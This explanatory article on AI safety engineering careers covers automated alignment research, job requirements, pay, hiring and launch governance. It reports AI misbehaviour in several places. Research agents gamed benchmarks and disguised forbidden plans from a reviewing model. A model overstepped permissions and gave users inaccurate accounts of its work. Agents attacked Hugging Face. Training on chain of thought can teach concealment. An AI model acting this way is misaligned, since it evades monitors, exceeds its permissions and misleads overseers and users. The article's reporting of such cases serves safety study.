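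The team compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result could have changed the training and tried again.

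Picking the best of 150 attempts also favors lucky ones. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the true value on average. The hidden benchmark partly protects against this, because the agents did not use it to choose their methods.

Anthropic's summary makes the human results look worse than they were. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' ideas. On the same page, Anthropic says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a far smaller lead.

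An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours, though the agents also need GPU time for their experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and refine what the agents find.

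They also tested whether agents do better when a person sets the initial direction. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. The agents had access to the same published research in every run, so this doesn't show that they can do without human ideas altogether.

In an early test on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on a set of Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had used those same tests to improve its data, so this is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks. Nobody tested whether the improvement would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

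Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied the tests' format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would not recognize it. The team caught these cases partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

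### What people still do

The study gives good evidence that people should still decide what to measure. When agents optimized for a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Someone has to notice a fault and then choose several tests that capture different sides of it. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, it found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It then added evaluations, including a badly configured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Automated researchers could now work on that fault, but they couldn't have before somebody defined it.

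People also have to judge results that no benchmark can settle, such as an agent's claim that a model has no hidden aims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that the most worrying outcome may be a convincing result with an error that neither people nor agents notice. The company may then go ahead believing the model is safe, whereas if the agents had failed to find a solution, it would know it didn't have one. The argument concerns future research programmes, and Chen's study can't test it because the team deliberately chose faults that are easy to score.

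There is less agreement about how long people will keep choosing which problems to study. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an April forerunner of the August study, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

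Anthropic also examined 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour during a real investigation. It showed models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the proposal from the best model in November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model in April 2026, the figure was 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the results don't show that models have better judgement in general. But the increase suggests that agents are getting better at a kind of decision that staff have mostly made themselves.

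People still do other tasks themselves, for reasons that no experiment has tested. The engineer in the reconstructed week had to persuade colleagues to ignore a result that looked good, get advice from a clinician and settle two borderline cases with a policy specialist. Agents can draft the messages and prepare the examples, but the company still needs someone to take responsibility for the decision.

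Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models it describes. The company publishes many of the limitations itself, but researchers elsewhere would need to repeat the work before anyone could assume the results hold for teams at other companies.

### The same project in three jobs

Now that agents write much of the code, it is easier to tell these jobs apart by what each person is responsible for than by how much they code. On the companion-character project, the work might divide like this.

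| | Research scientist | Safety research engineer | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | Mainly the scientist, who asks why models give worse advice as a chat gets longer | Often the engineer with product and policy staff, who ask whether new training data fixes this character | Mainly the people who will use the system, who need a faster way to review long chats |
| What counts as finished? | An explanation that holds up in further experiments | A lower failure rate in the next release, without much over-refusal | A tool or filter that works reliably for everyone who needs it |
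| Who uses the output? | Other researchers, and engineers looking for a fix | The teams that train and release the model | Researchers, policy staff and the live product |
| Who maintains it? | Often nobody, once the paper is out | The engineer, until another team takes over | The software engineer's team |

The evidence is clearest for software engineers. OpenAI wants its safety software engineers to learn how researchers and policy writers work, then build tools for them to label data and review failures. The engineer would be responsible for these tools from start to finish and would make them faster and easier to use, so that colleagues can fix safety problems sooner. OpenAI does not require direct experience of machine learning.

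Anthropic's *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards* advertisement describes work closer to the live product. The engineer turns experimental safety techniques into dependable systems, and builds the monitoring, automatic tests and rollback tools that keep them running. Suppose the safety research engineer has a prototype classifier that takes two seconds to check a message. That is fine for an overnight experiment. If the product receives 1,000 messages a second, the average number of checks in progress is

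1,000 messages per second × 2 seconds = 2,000

and each user waits two seconds longer for a reply. If the infrastructure engineer reduces the time to 0.1 seconds, only 100 checks will be in progress at once, and users will barely notice the delay. The classifier's accuracy may not have changed at all, but the company can now afford to use it.

The line between scientist and research engineer is much harder to draw, particularly at senior levels. In *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026), Anthropic tells applicants that they will define the team's research agenda, choose their own projects and decide when to drop an idea. By the first test in the table, that is a scientist's job. The difference is that the team then tries its prototypes on past data and a small part of live traffic, and hands the successful ones to the teams that run Anthropic's production safeguards.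 A more junior research engineer would probably have less freedom.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team gave its members similar freedom in 2025. They could generally choose what to work on if they could convince Shah it would be useful and find enough colleagues to join them. Those working on the company's Frontier Safety Framework had somewhat less choice because they had particular tasks to complete.

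Maintenance is the easiest of the four responsibilities to neglect. A scientist can abandon experimental code after publishing a finding, but when an evaluation runs before every release, someone has to update the scenarios and recheck the grader each time the model changes. In the reconstructed week, a small change to shared code made a test of long conversations run short ones instead. If nobody had been responsible for that test, the team might have released the character because of the 1% result.

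### From separate titles to "member of technical staff"

Older career advice often divided safety research between leads, who proposed and directed projects, and contributors, who helped carry them out. Research engineers were usually contributors. General advice on machine-learning careers placed them on the same projects as scientists, while software engineers built the platforms that supported many projects. But titles were never consistent. Some companies reserved the title of scientist for people with doctorates, though a senior research engineer on an industrial team might do essentially the same work.

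In early 2025 Google DeepMind's AGI safety team advertised separately for research scientists and research engineers. It told strong software engineers with some background in machine learning to apply for the engineering job, and planned to focus on engineers in its first round of hiring. By 2026 it thought of the two jobs as a single role, "member of technical staff", with some people closer to research and others to engineering. It told applicants that researchers need to be fairly skilled engineers, and that it cares mostly about how productive they are with coding agents, which it allows in its engineering interviews.

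Part of the reason was that, as Shah had told Wiblin in December 2025, the work needed people who would get obvious improvements into Gemini rather than look for the ideal method and write a paper about it. The job therefore involved more software engineering, relative to machine-learning research, than even a year earlier. Shah still valued research skills, because anyone who puts a safety measure into a model needs good evaluations to test it and has to avoid tuning the measure to those evaluations.

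The distinction between research and engineering hasn't disappeared elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the 2025 study, asked staff to place their role on a five-point scale from "all research" to "all engineering". The scale suggests a difference of degree, but one the company evidently still thought worth recording. Anthropic is also building its Safeguards Labs team with roughly three researchers for every software engineer, and both Anthropic and OpenAI advertise engineering jobs separately from research.

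Shah's account seems to conflict with Anthropic's. He said that ideas were plentiful and implementation was the difficulty, while Anthropic reported six months later that Claude could carry out well-defined experiments and that people were most useful for choosing goals. Some of the conflict arises because implementation involves more than writing code. An agent can write the code for a new safety measure in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out whether it makes Gemini worse in Portuguese and convince the people responsible for Gemini to accept it. Shah also gave his interview before most of the increase in AI-led work at Anthropic, so writing the code may have been a larger part of the difficulty then. But his team's 2026 plan to put more of its research into practice suggests that implementers are still needed.

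## What employers ask for, test and pay

Google DeepMind needs people who can implement safety measures, so it will consider applicants without a background in safety research. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists such research only as a preferred qualification. The minimum is a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development or machine learning, and some work with research teams. OpenAI asks for much more in one advertisement and for less in another.

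The table compares eight jobs. The Character.AI details come from Built In's copy of the job listing and describe what the company wanted before it went bankrupt. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* is on the same team as the senior job described earlier.

| Company | Role | Date | Degree | Years of experience | Prior safety work | Main technical skills | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
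| Character.AI | AI Safety & Alignment | June 2026 | PhD or equivalent experience | No minimum | Useful | GPUs, data pipelines, reinforcement learning | $225,000–$400,000 |
| OpenAI | Robustness & Safety Training | Undated | PhD or other degree in a related field | 4 or more | All 4 years in AI safety | RLHF, adversarial training | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety | Undated | None listed | No minimum | Not needed | Experiments, data, evaluation or infrastructure | $380,000–$500,000 |
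| OpenAI | Misalignment Research | April 2026 | PhD or master's useful | 4 or more | Red teaming, security research or a related field | Adversarial machine learning | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | March 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | "Significant", no number | Some familiarity | Python, machine-learning experiments | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards Labs | Undated | Bachelor's or equivalent | Depends on level | Useful | Python, large datasets | $350,000–$850,000 |
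| Anthropic | Applied Safety (now closed) | Undated | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | 4 or more, in software or machine learning | Useful | Python, data pipelines | $320,000–$405,000 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | August 2026 | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | 3 | Preferred | Software or machine learning; training large models preferred | $174,000–$253,000 |

Some of the requirements in the table are flexible. OpenAI introduces its criteria with the words "You might thrive in this role if you", so having three years of safety work instead of four may not rule someone out. Anthropic tells applicants for Alignment Science that they don't need every skill on the list.

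### Base pay and equity

Google DeepMind adds a target bonus of 15% to its base pay. Someone at the top of its range who earned the full target would receive about $291,000 in cash, which is less than the bottom of Anthropic's range for Alignment Science. All three companies also offer equity (shares or rights to shares), but these advertisements don't state its value, so they don't show which company pays the most in total.

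Equity also varies in how easily staff can sell it. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, trade on the stock market, but staff at an unlisted company may have to wait until it arranges a sale. Google warns that its grants are discretionary and need approval from Alphabet's board. It is unclear from Built In's copy whether Character.AI's range included equity. Any shares its staff received may now be worth little, because a bankrupt company pays its creditors before its shareholders.

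A wide pay range usually means the employer would hire at several levels. Anthropic lists $350,000 to $850,000 for Safeguards Labs and says the years of experience required depend on the job's internal level, so a fairly junior applicant should expect pay near the bottom of the range.

In 2024 Anthropic offered $280,000 to $600,000 for *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*. By January 2026 the range on Anthropic's site was $315,000 to $340,000, and an Anthropic alignment job paid in pounds offered £250,000 to £270,000. In March the dollar range became $350,000 to $500,000, and Fast AI Jobs showed the same figures in July. The bottom of the range has risen by a quarter since 2024. The top fell and then rose, probably because Anthropic was recruiting at different levels.

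Research engineers earn slightly more than software engineers on comparable teams. Anthropic's pay range is $350,000 to $500,000 for its *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* role and $320,000 to $485,000 for *Software Engineer, Safeguards*. Pay can differ more between teams at the same company. At OpenAI, the range for *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) starts at $250,000, while the range for Agent Safety starts at $380,000.

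### What the skills are for

Most machine-learning software uses Python, and Anthropic conducts all its Alignment Science interviews in Python. An engineer might use it to write the script that runs the crash-diet evaluation and saves the results.

Experience with GPUs matters because a large model doesn't fit on one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because they also store the direction in which to adjust each parameter and running averages of past adjustments. That comes to 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed to process the conversations. The engineer who retrains a companion character has to split the work across these GPUs and find out what went wrong when a run fails. Some faults leave the model slightly worse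 without stopping the run, and an engineer who misses one may wrongly conclude that the mitigation failed.

A data pipeline is the software that turns raw conversations into clean, labelled examples for training and testing. Errors in it can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a character gives dangerous advice in 10% of unfamiliar conversations, and a faulty pipeline has put 30% of the test conversations into the training data. If the character handles all of those correctly, the measured failure rate will be 7%. To prevent this, the engineer has to remove near-duplicates before dividing the data into training and test sets.

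OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role calls for experience with reinforcement learning. An engineer needs it, for example, when the reward keeps rising during training but clinicians like the replies less and less. The cause could be the reward model, a KL penalty that is too weak, or a set of prompts with too few harmless requests. Each cause has a different fix, and trying every fix on a large model would be expensive.

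OpenAI also wants people with "mathematical rigor" who can turn vague research questions into measurable experiments. A common statistical task is to decide how many conversations a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent conversations with each version of the model. A fall from 4% to 2% needs about 1,140 conversations per version, and a fall from 4% to 3% needs about 5,300. An engineer who does this calculation first won't spend a week on a test that was too small to answer the question.

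Anthropic's Safeguards Labs job requires clear writing because the team's findings have to inform decisions by research, product and trust-and-safety staff. Applicants also have to write clearly about why they want to work at Anthropic on the application form. The company says it values this answer highly and that great answers are often 200–400 words long.

### Whether the job needs a PhD

Character.AI asked for a PhD "or equivalent experience". Anthropic says in its Alignment Science advertisement that candidates don't need formal credentials, but further down it requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Both companies would therefore accept experience in place of the degree, though Character.AI expected more training.

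The difference may come partly from the type of work. Character.AI described its job as foundational research, and Built In labels it "Expert/Leader". But Anthropic's job is also exploratory research, so the type of work can't be the whole explanation. A small company may also have few senior scientists to train a newcomer, and so have more reason to look for someone who can already run a research project. Employers also differ in what they accept as proof of ability. OpenAI describes itself as "not credential-driven" in its *Interview guide*, yet its *Researcher, Alignment* asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience. For Misalignment Research, it calls a PhD or master's degree "nice to have but not required".

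Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* provides the best evidence on who gets hired. About half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no machine learning experience before joining. Some never went to college. These figures cover all technical staff, not only safety engineers, and Anthropic has an interest in encouraging applications.

They also don't show how much a PhD helps, because Anthropic doesn't publish the share of applicants who have one. If half of the applicants had PhDs too, people with and without one would have the same chance of getting a job. If only a fifth had them, a PhD holder's chance would be four times as high, though the cause might be the research experience and not the degree.

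The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is more cautious than Anthropic. It says in *AI safety technical research* that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD and that many, but not all, technical safety jobs require one. Some of the article's evidence dates from 2020 to 2023. The article also repeats two tests for aspiring engineers. Google DeepMind once said that it would probably interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to hear from anyone who could, within a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Coding agents have made both tasks easier, so finishing one is now weaker evidence of skill. An applicant would also have to explain their choices and how they checked the result.

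A PhD is probably most useful to someone who wants to choose research questions. For an engineering job, four or five years of building and testing models may prepare someone just as well and pay better. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence on the company's direction. It adds that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author.

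### Whether it needs experience in safety

OpenAI's two advertisements offer the same base pay but set different experience requirements. For Robustness & Safety Training, OpenAI wants at least four years in AI safety. For Agent Safety, it requires no safety or alignment experience and welcomes people who have only recently realised that the subject matters.

The jobs differ mainly in who sets the direction. The robustness job is for a senior researcher who will choose research strategies and work with legal and policy staff. For Agent Safety, OpenAI wants "strong executors" who can take an unclear problem, run the experiments and get the result into training. Knowing the field's past mistakes helps in both jobs, but someone who chooses a strategy for a whole team can waste far more time by repeating one.

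Few people have the four years in the field that OpenAI wants for the robustness job. Anyone who has them at the end of 2026 must have started by the end of 2022, and 80,000 Hours estimated that only around 300 people were then working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI. OpenAI's pool is larger because it also counts work on fairness, bias and robustness, but several companies are competing for the same people. Agents that work through tools for hours are newer than the field, so hardly anyone can have spent four years making them safe.

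OpenAI asks Misalignment Research applicants for four or more years of experience in red teaming, security research, adversarial machine learning or a related field. A security engineer who has never worked on a chatbot could meet this requirement. They would already know how to look for the assumption that makes a defence fail, but would have to learn how training changes a model.

A capable engineer who is new to safety might improve a grader by showing it the model's chain of thought, without knowing that this can teach the model to hide its intentions. But OpenAI and Anthropic both made that mistake while employing experienced safety researchers, so experience alone doesn't prevent it. Automatic checks and a careful reviewer would help both newcomers and veterans. No company has published figures on which group does better. It seems reasonable to ask for experience from those who set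 a team's direction, and to hire others for technical skill as long as newcomers work with someone who knows the field.

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team considers motivation as well as experience. It looks for people who accept that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and who feel responsible for doing something about it. Shared aims may help a team work quickly, but this criterion could put off good engineers who worry more about present harms, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The team says its members still disagree considerably about the details and the best plan.

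### The hiring process

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team described its whole hiring process in a 2026 post. It asks applicants for a CV and strongly encourages them to add a note with one paragraph on why they would suit the team and one on why they want to join. The team asks for simple, blunt language, accepts bullet points and promises that a person will read the note. It asks people whose previous jobs had nothing to do with extreme risks from AI to explain in the note why they want to change direction, because it finds motivation hard to judge from a CV.

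Those who pass this stage have a short screening interview, which the team designed so that long practice would help little. It has no "leetcode" questions, the short algorithm puzzles many software companies set. A fairly small number of applicants then have about four remote interviews on a range of topics. In the engineering interviews they can use coding agents as much as they like, and the team expects most people who don't use them to fail. A very small number go on to interviews that match them with a team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

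When an AI agent can write the code, interviewers have to test other abilities. A suitable exercise might give candidates a suspiciously good test result, like the one in the reconstructed week, and an hour to find out whether the model really improved. Candidates might run out of time if they read every file unaided, and could be wrong if they accepted the agent's first answer.

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to write their own first draft of an application and then use Claude to improve it. They can also prepare for interviews with Claude, but they can't use AI in live interviews or take-home tests unless Anthropic says so. Anthropic had barred applicants from using AI tools in May 2025 but relaxed the ban within months, Fortune (2025) reported.

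Anthropic's applicants write code live in shared online tools during technical interviews. They can look things up, but should know basic syntax and standard libraries well enough not to lose time. The company gives no feedback on interviews, and lets people apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their skills or experience have changed materially.

An interview without AI tests whether someone understands code well enough to notice an agent's mistakes. An interview with AI is closer to how Anthropic's staff now work, since Claude writes most of the code they merge. Both are useful, and a company could include one of each. Anthropic's rules on AI use in interviews date from July 2025, before most of its shift to code written by Claude, and the company planned to review them regularly. Applicants should ask the recruiter about the rules before each stage and practise with and without AI.

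According to OpenAI's guide, hiring begins with a CV review, which typically takes a week, followed by introductory calls. OpenAI's recruiters say that the person who first contacted an applicant usually also guides them through a technical screen. The skills assessment varies by team and may be a take-home project, a technical test or a coding session with an interviewer. Final interviews typically take four to six hours, with four to six people, over one or two days. If OpenAI keeps to the response times in its guide, an applicant will wait about four weeks for answers, plus the time it takes to schedule and complete each stage.

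For engineering interviews, OpenAI looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, the best possible performance and good test coverage. Its interview guide doesn't mention coding agents. *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025), an outside guide on Harvard University's careers site, warns that the coding questions are very hard and test general software engineering more than machine learning. The outside guide promotes a longer one by the firm that wrote it, and it covers OpenAI as a whole, so a safety team's interviews may differ.

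### Fellowships and residencies

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, working on a research project with an experienced mentor. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the best-known independent fellowship, and its mentors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) gives admission rates for several programmes, and Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists their pay and deadlines.

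| Programme | Length | Pay | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR (part-time, online) | About 3 months | None | About 20% in autumn 2025, for people who applied to 3–5 projects |
| MATS fellowship | 10–12 weeks | About $5,000 a month, plus housing or help with it | About 5% in summer 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | At most 1.6% in autumn 2025 |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Up to 30 people a year |

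The Anthropic figure comes from a cohort of 32 fellows and more than 2,000 applications. Anthropic said in one version of its advertisement that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, and in another that 25–50% had. If 25–50% of the 32 fellows received an offer, that would be 8 to 16 people, or less than 1% of those who applied. These rates may overstate the programme's effect, because people who can beat 98% of applicants might have found a job without it.

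Rumage (2026) reports in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that applicants need no publications or earlier machine-learning experience. But with so many applicants, those who get in may have far more than the minimum. According to the *Roadmap*, anecdotal evidence suggests that the typical person on a selective full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference or an equivalent achievement. Likewise, people hired through job advertisements that ask only for a bachelor's degree may have much more than that.

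Applying takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer: 4 on the general form, 13 on forms for individual mentors, 2 on a coding assessment and 3 on a work test. Other programmes ask similar questions, so yeedrag could reuse the answers.

Programmes can close applications months before they start. MATS closed applications in early September 2026 for the cohort that begins in January 2027. Stipends may matter to people who would have to leave a job. MATS gave its autumn 2026 fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing, so they did not have to pay for experiments themselves.

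Residencies tend to suit people who already have a career. The University of Miami's *Get a Job at OpenAI* (2025) describes OpenAI's six-month paid residency for researchers and software engineers who want to move into AI, though not specifically into safety. Anthropic has a residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, according to Larkin.

### Public projects and moves from software engineering

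People can show their ability through a public project without going through an admissions committee. Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or contributions to open-source software at the top of their CV. The *Roadmap* gives finished work much more weight than the name of a programme. This route has no pool of applicants, so nobody can calculate its success rate.

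For a safety engineering job, a small project that covers the whole process would be more convincing than a large unfinished one. An applicant could write 200 risky and 200 harmless conversations about dieting, check a grader against human labels, fine-tune a small open model and publish the results with the code. The write-up should include what didn't work. An interviewer can then ask why the applicant chose those conversations, or why the model refused more often after fine-tuning, and the applicant can't easily get those answers from an AI agent.

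Software engineers may not need a fellowship. 80,000 Hours says strong ones could apply for jobs on experimental safety teams straight away, even without a background in machine learning. It also reports seeing exceptionally talented people move into safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. The *Roadmap* estimates that a full-time transition typically takes a year or more, or several months in the optimistic case. Both sources rely on their authors' experience rather than a survey.

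An engineer who already builds data pipelines or runs large systems could first apply for jobs that need those skills, such as Anthropic's safeguards roles, while working on a public project in the evenings, which costs less than resigning to study. Those who lack practice with language models can use the public curriculum of ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers moving into alignment. The bootcamp pays for travel and accommodation for those it admits. Engineers could also take an ordinary machine-learning job. 80,000 Hours considers this the best test of fit for many people, and it leaves them with a career if safety work doesn't suit them.

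## How much say safety engineers have over a launch

A safety engineer will eventually produce a result that counts against a release. Someone more senior then decides what to do about it.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI has separate leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. They all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a company statement in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). An engineer's result would normally go through one of these leads. If it concerns a severe risk covered by the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Since September 2024, a committee of OpenAI's board has also had the authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

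Safety engineers had no veto over a launch under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision after internal reviewers had commented on the findings. Engineers have no veto under Google DeepMind's procedure either. They supply measurements for the safety case, and a corporate governance body decides whether it is good enough.

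Engineers have more influence over what the decision-makers read than over the decision itself. In the crash-diet evaluation, the estimated failure rate of 4.5% was under the 5% limit, but the widest interval reached 7.4%. A launch summary that gives only the 4.5% estimate makes approval much more likely.

The published frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks. A finding about flattery or diet advice goes through a company's ordinary launch checks, which outsiders know less about. In April 2025 OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, and promised only afterwards to let such doubts block a launch.

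### The launch that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI called off a much bigger release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to do longer tasks in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex with less human help. In internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Jain did not say which ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

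The new model was better in one respect, because it was less "lazy", or less likely to give up on a hard task. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Suppose the old model finishes 70% of hard tasks and oversteps its permissions in 0.5%, while the new one finishes 80% and oversteps in 2%. Over a million hard tasks, the new model would finish 100,000 more and overstep in 15,000 more. More testing would let engineers measure both rates more precisely, but the company would still have to decide how many finished tasks are worth one unauthorised action.

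This is the best evidence that test results can stop a product. OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release, citing its own staff's test results. But the circumstances made it easier to hold the model back. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it had another model ready. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol the next day at a fifth of Astra's price, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Jain explained the decision in public, but that doesn't establish who made it.

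### Closed and merged teams

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the teams that do this testing and research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) covers every change in the table except the last, which the Financial Times reported.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, after both its leaders left |
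| October 2024 | Closed AGI Readiness when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Disbanded Mission Alignment after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Put all safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, as Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |
| End of July 2026 | Divided the work of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams |

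OpenAI disputes the last entry and says it has not disbanded the Preparedness team, but it doesn't deny that senior staff in existing teams now cover biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

The Superalignment case is the most damaging for OpenAI. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing, but Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said on leaving that it had been "struggling for compute". Without GPUs, engineers can't finish their experiments, whatever their formal position in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later reaffirmed the 20% pledge. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by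 August 2024.

The 2026 changes are harder to interpret. Nobody appears to have lost a job when OpenAI divided up the Preparedness work. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, but Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* also quotes an unnamed source who saw the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. People leave for many reasons, so the number of departures is weak evidence of who won arguments over safety.

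Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the July merger in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles "have come down greatly", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The faster pace had made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work. Chen wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

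The memo is good evidence that engineers have less time, because Chen had little reason to exaggerate the problem to his own staff. If a release cycle shrinks from twelve weeks to six and a thorough evaluation still takes three, testing goes from a quarter of the cycle to half of it, which gives managers a stronger reason to ask for a shorter test.

A merged team can change a model while it is still in training, and its warnings are less likely to go unread in a separate department. But its managers are also responsible for research progress, which may make them slower to insist on a delay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the merger, so the company can hold back a model under the new structure, at least sometimes.

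### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies doing. Both accounts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). The three fired researchers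 also wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter describes. It also says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

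Nobody outside can settle this without the investigation's findings. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to share information with an outside investigator can break a sharing rule in good faith. Some facts favour OpenAI's version. All three had criticised the industry publicly for weeks, and in September Korbak said he was glad OpenAI let him do so. But the company has not described the breach, so colleagues who work with outsiders can't easily tell what to avoid. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they "could be next, without being told why".

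OpenAI had also fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was on the Superalignment team, and the other had spent time on it.

### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson resigned the week the dismissals became public. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. That is about one launch every three and a half months. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

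Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He thinks this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures get worse as models become more capable. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He wants laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he met at OpenAI had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

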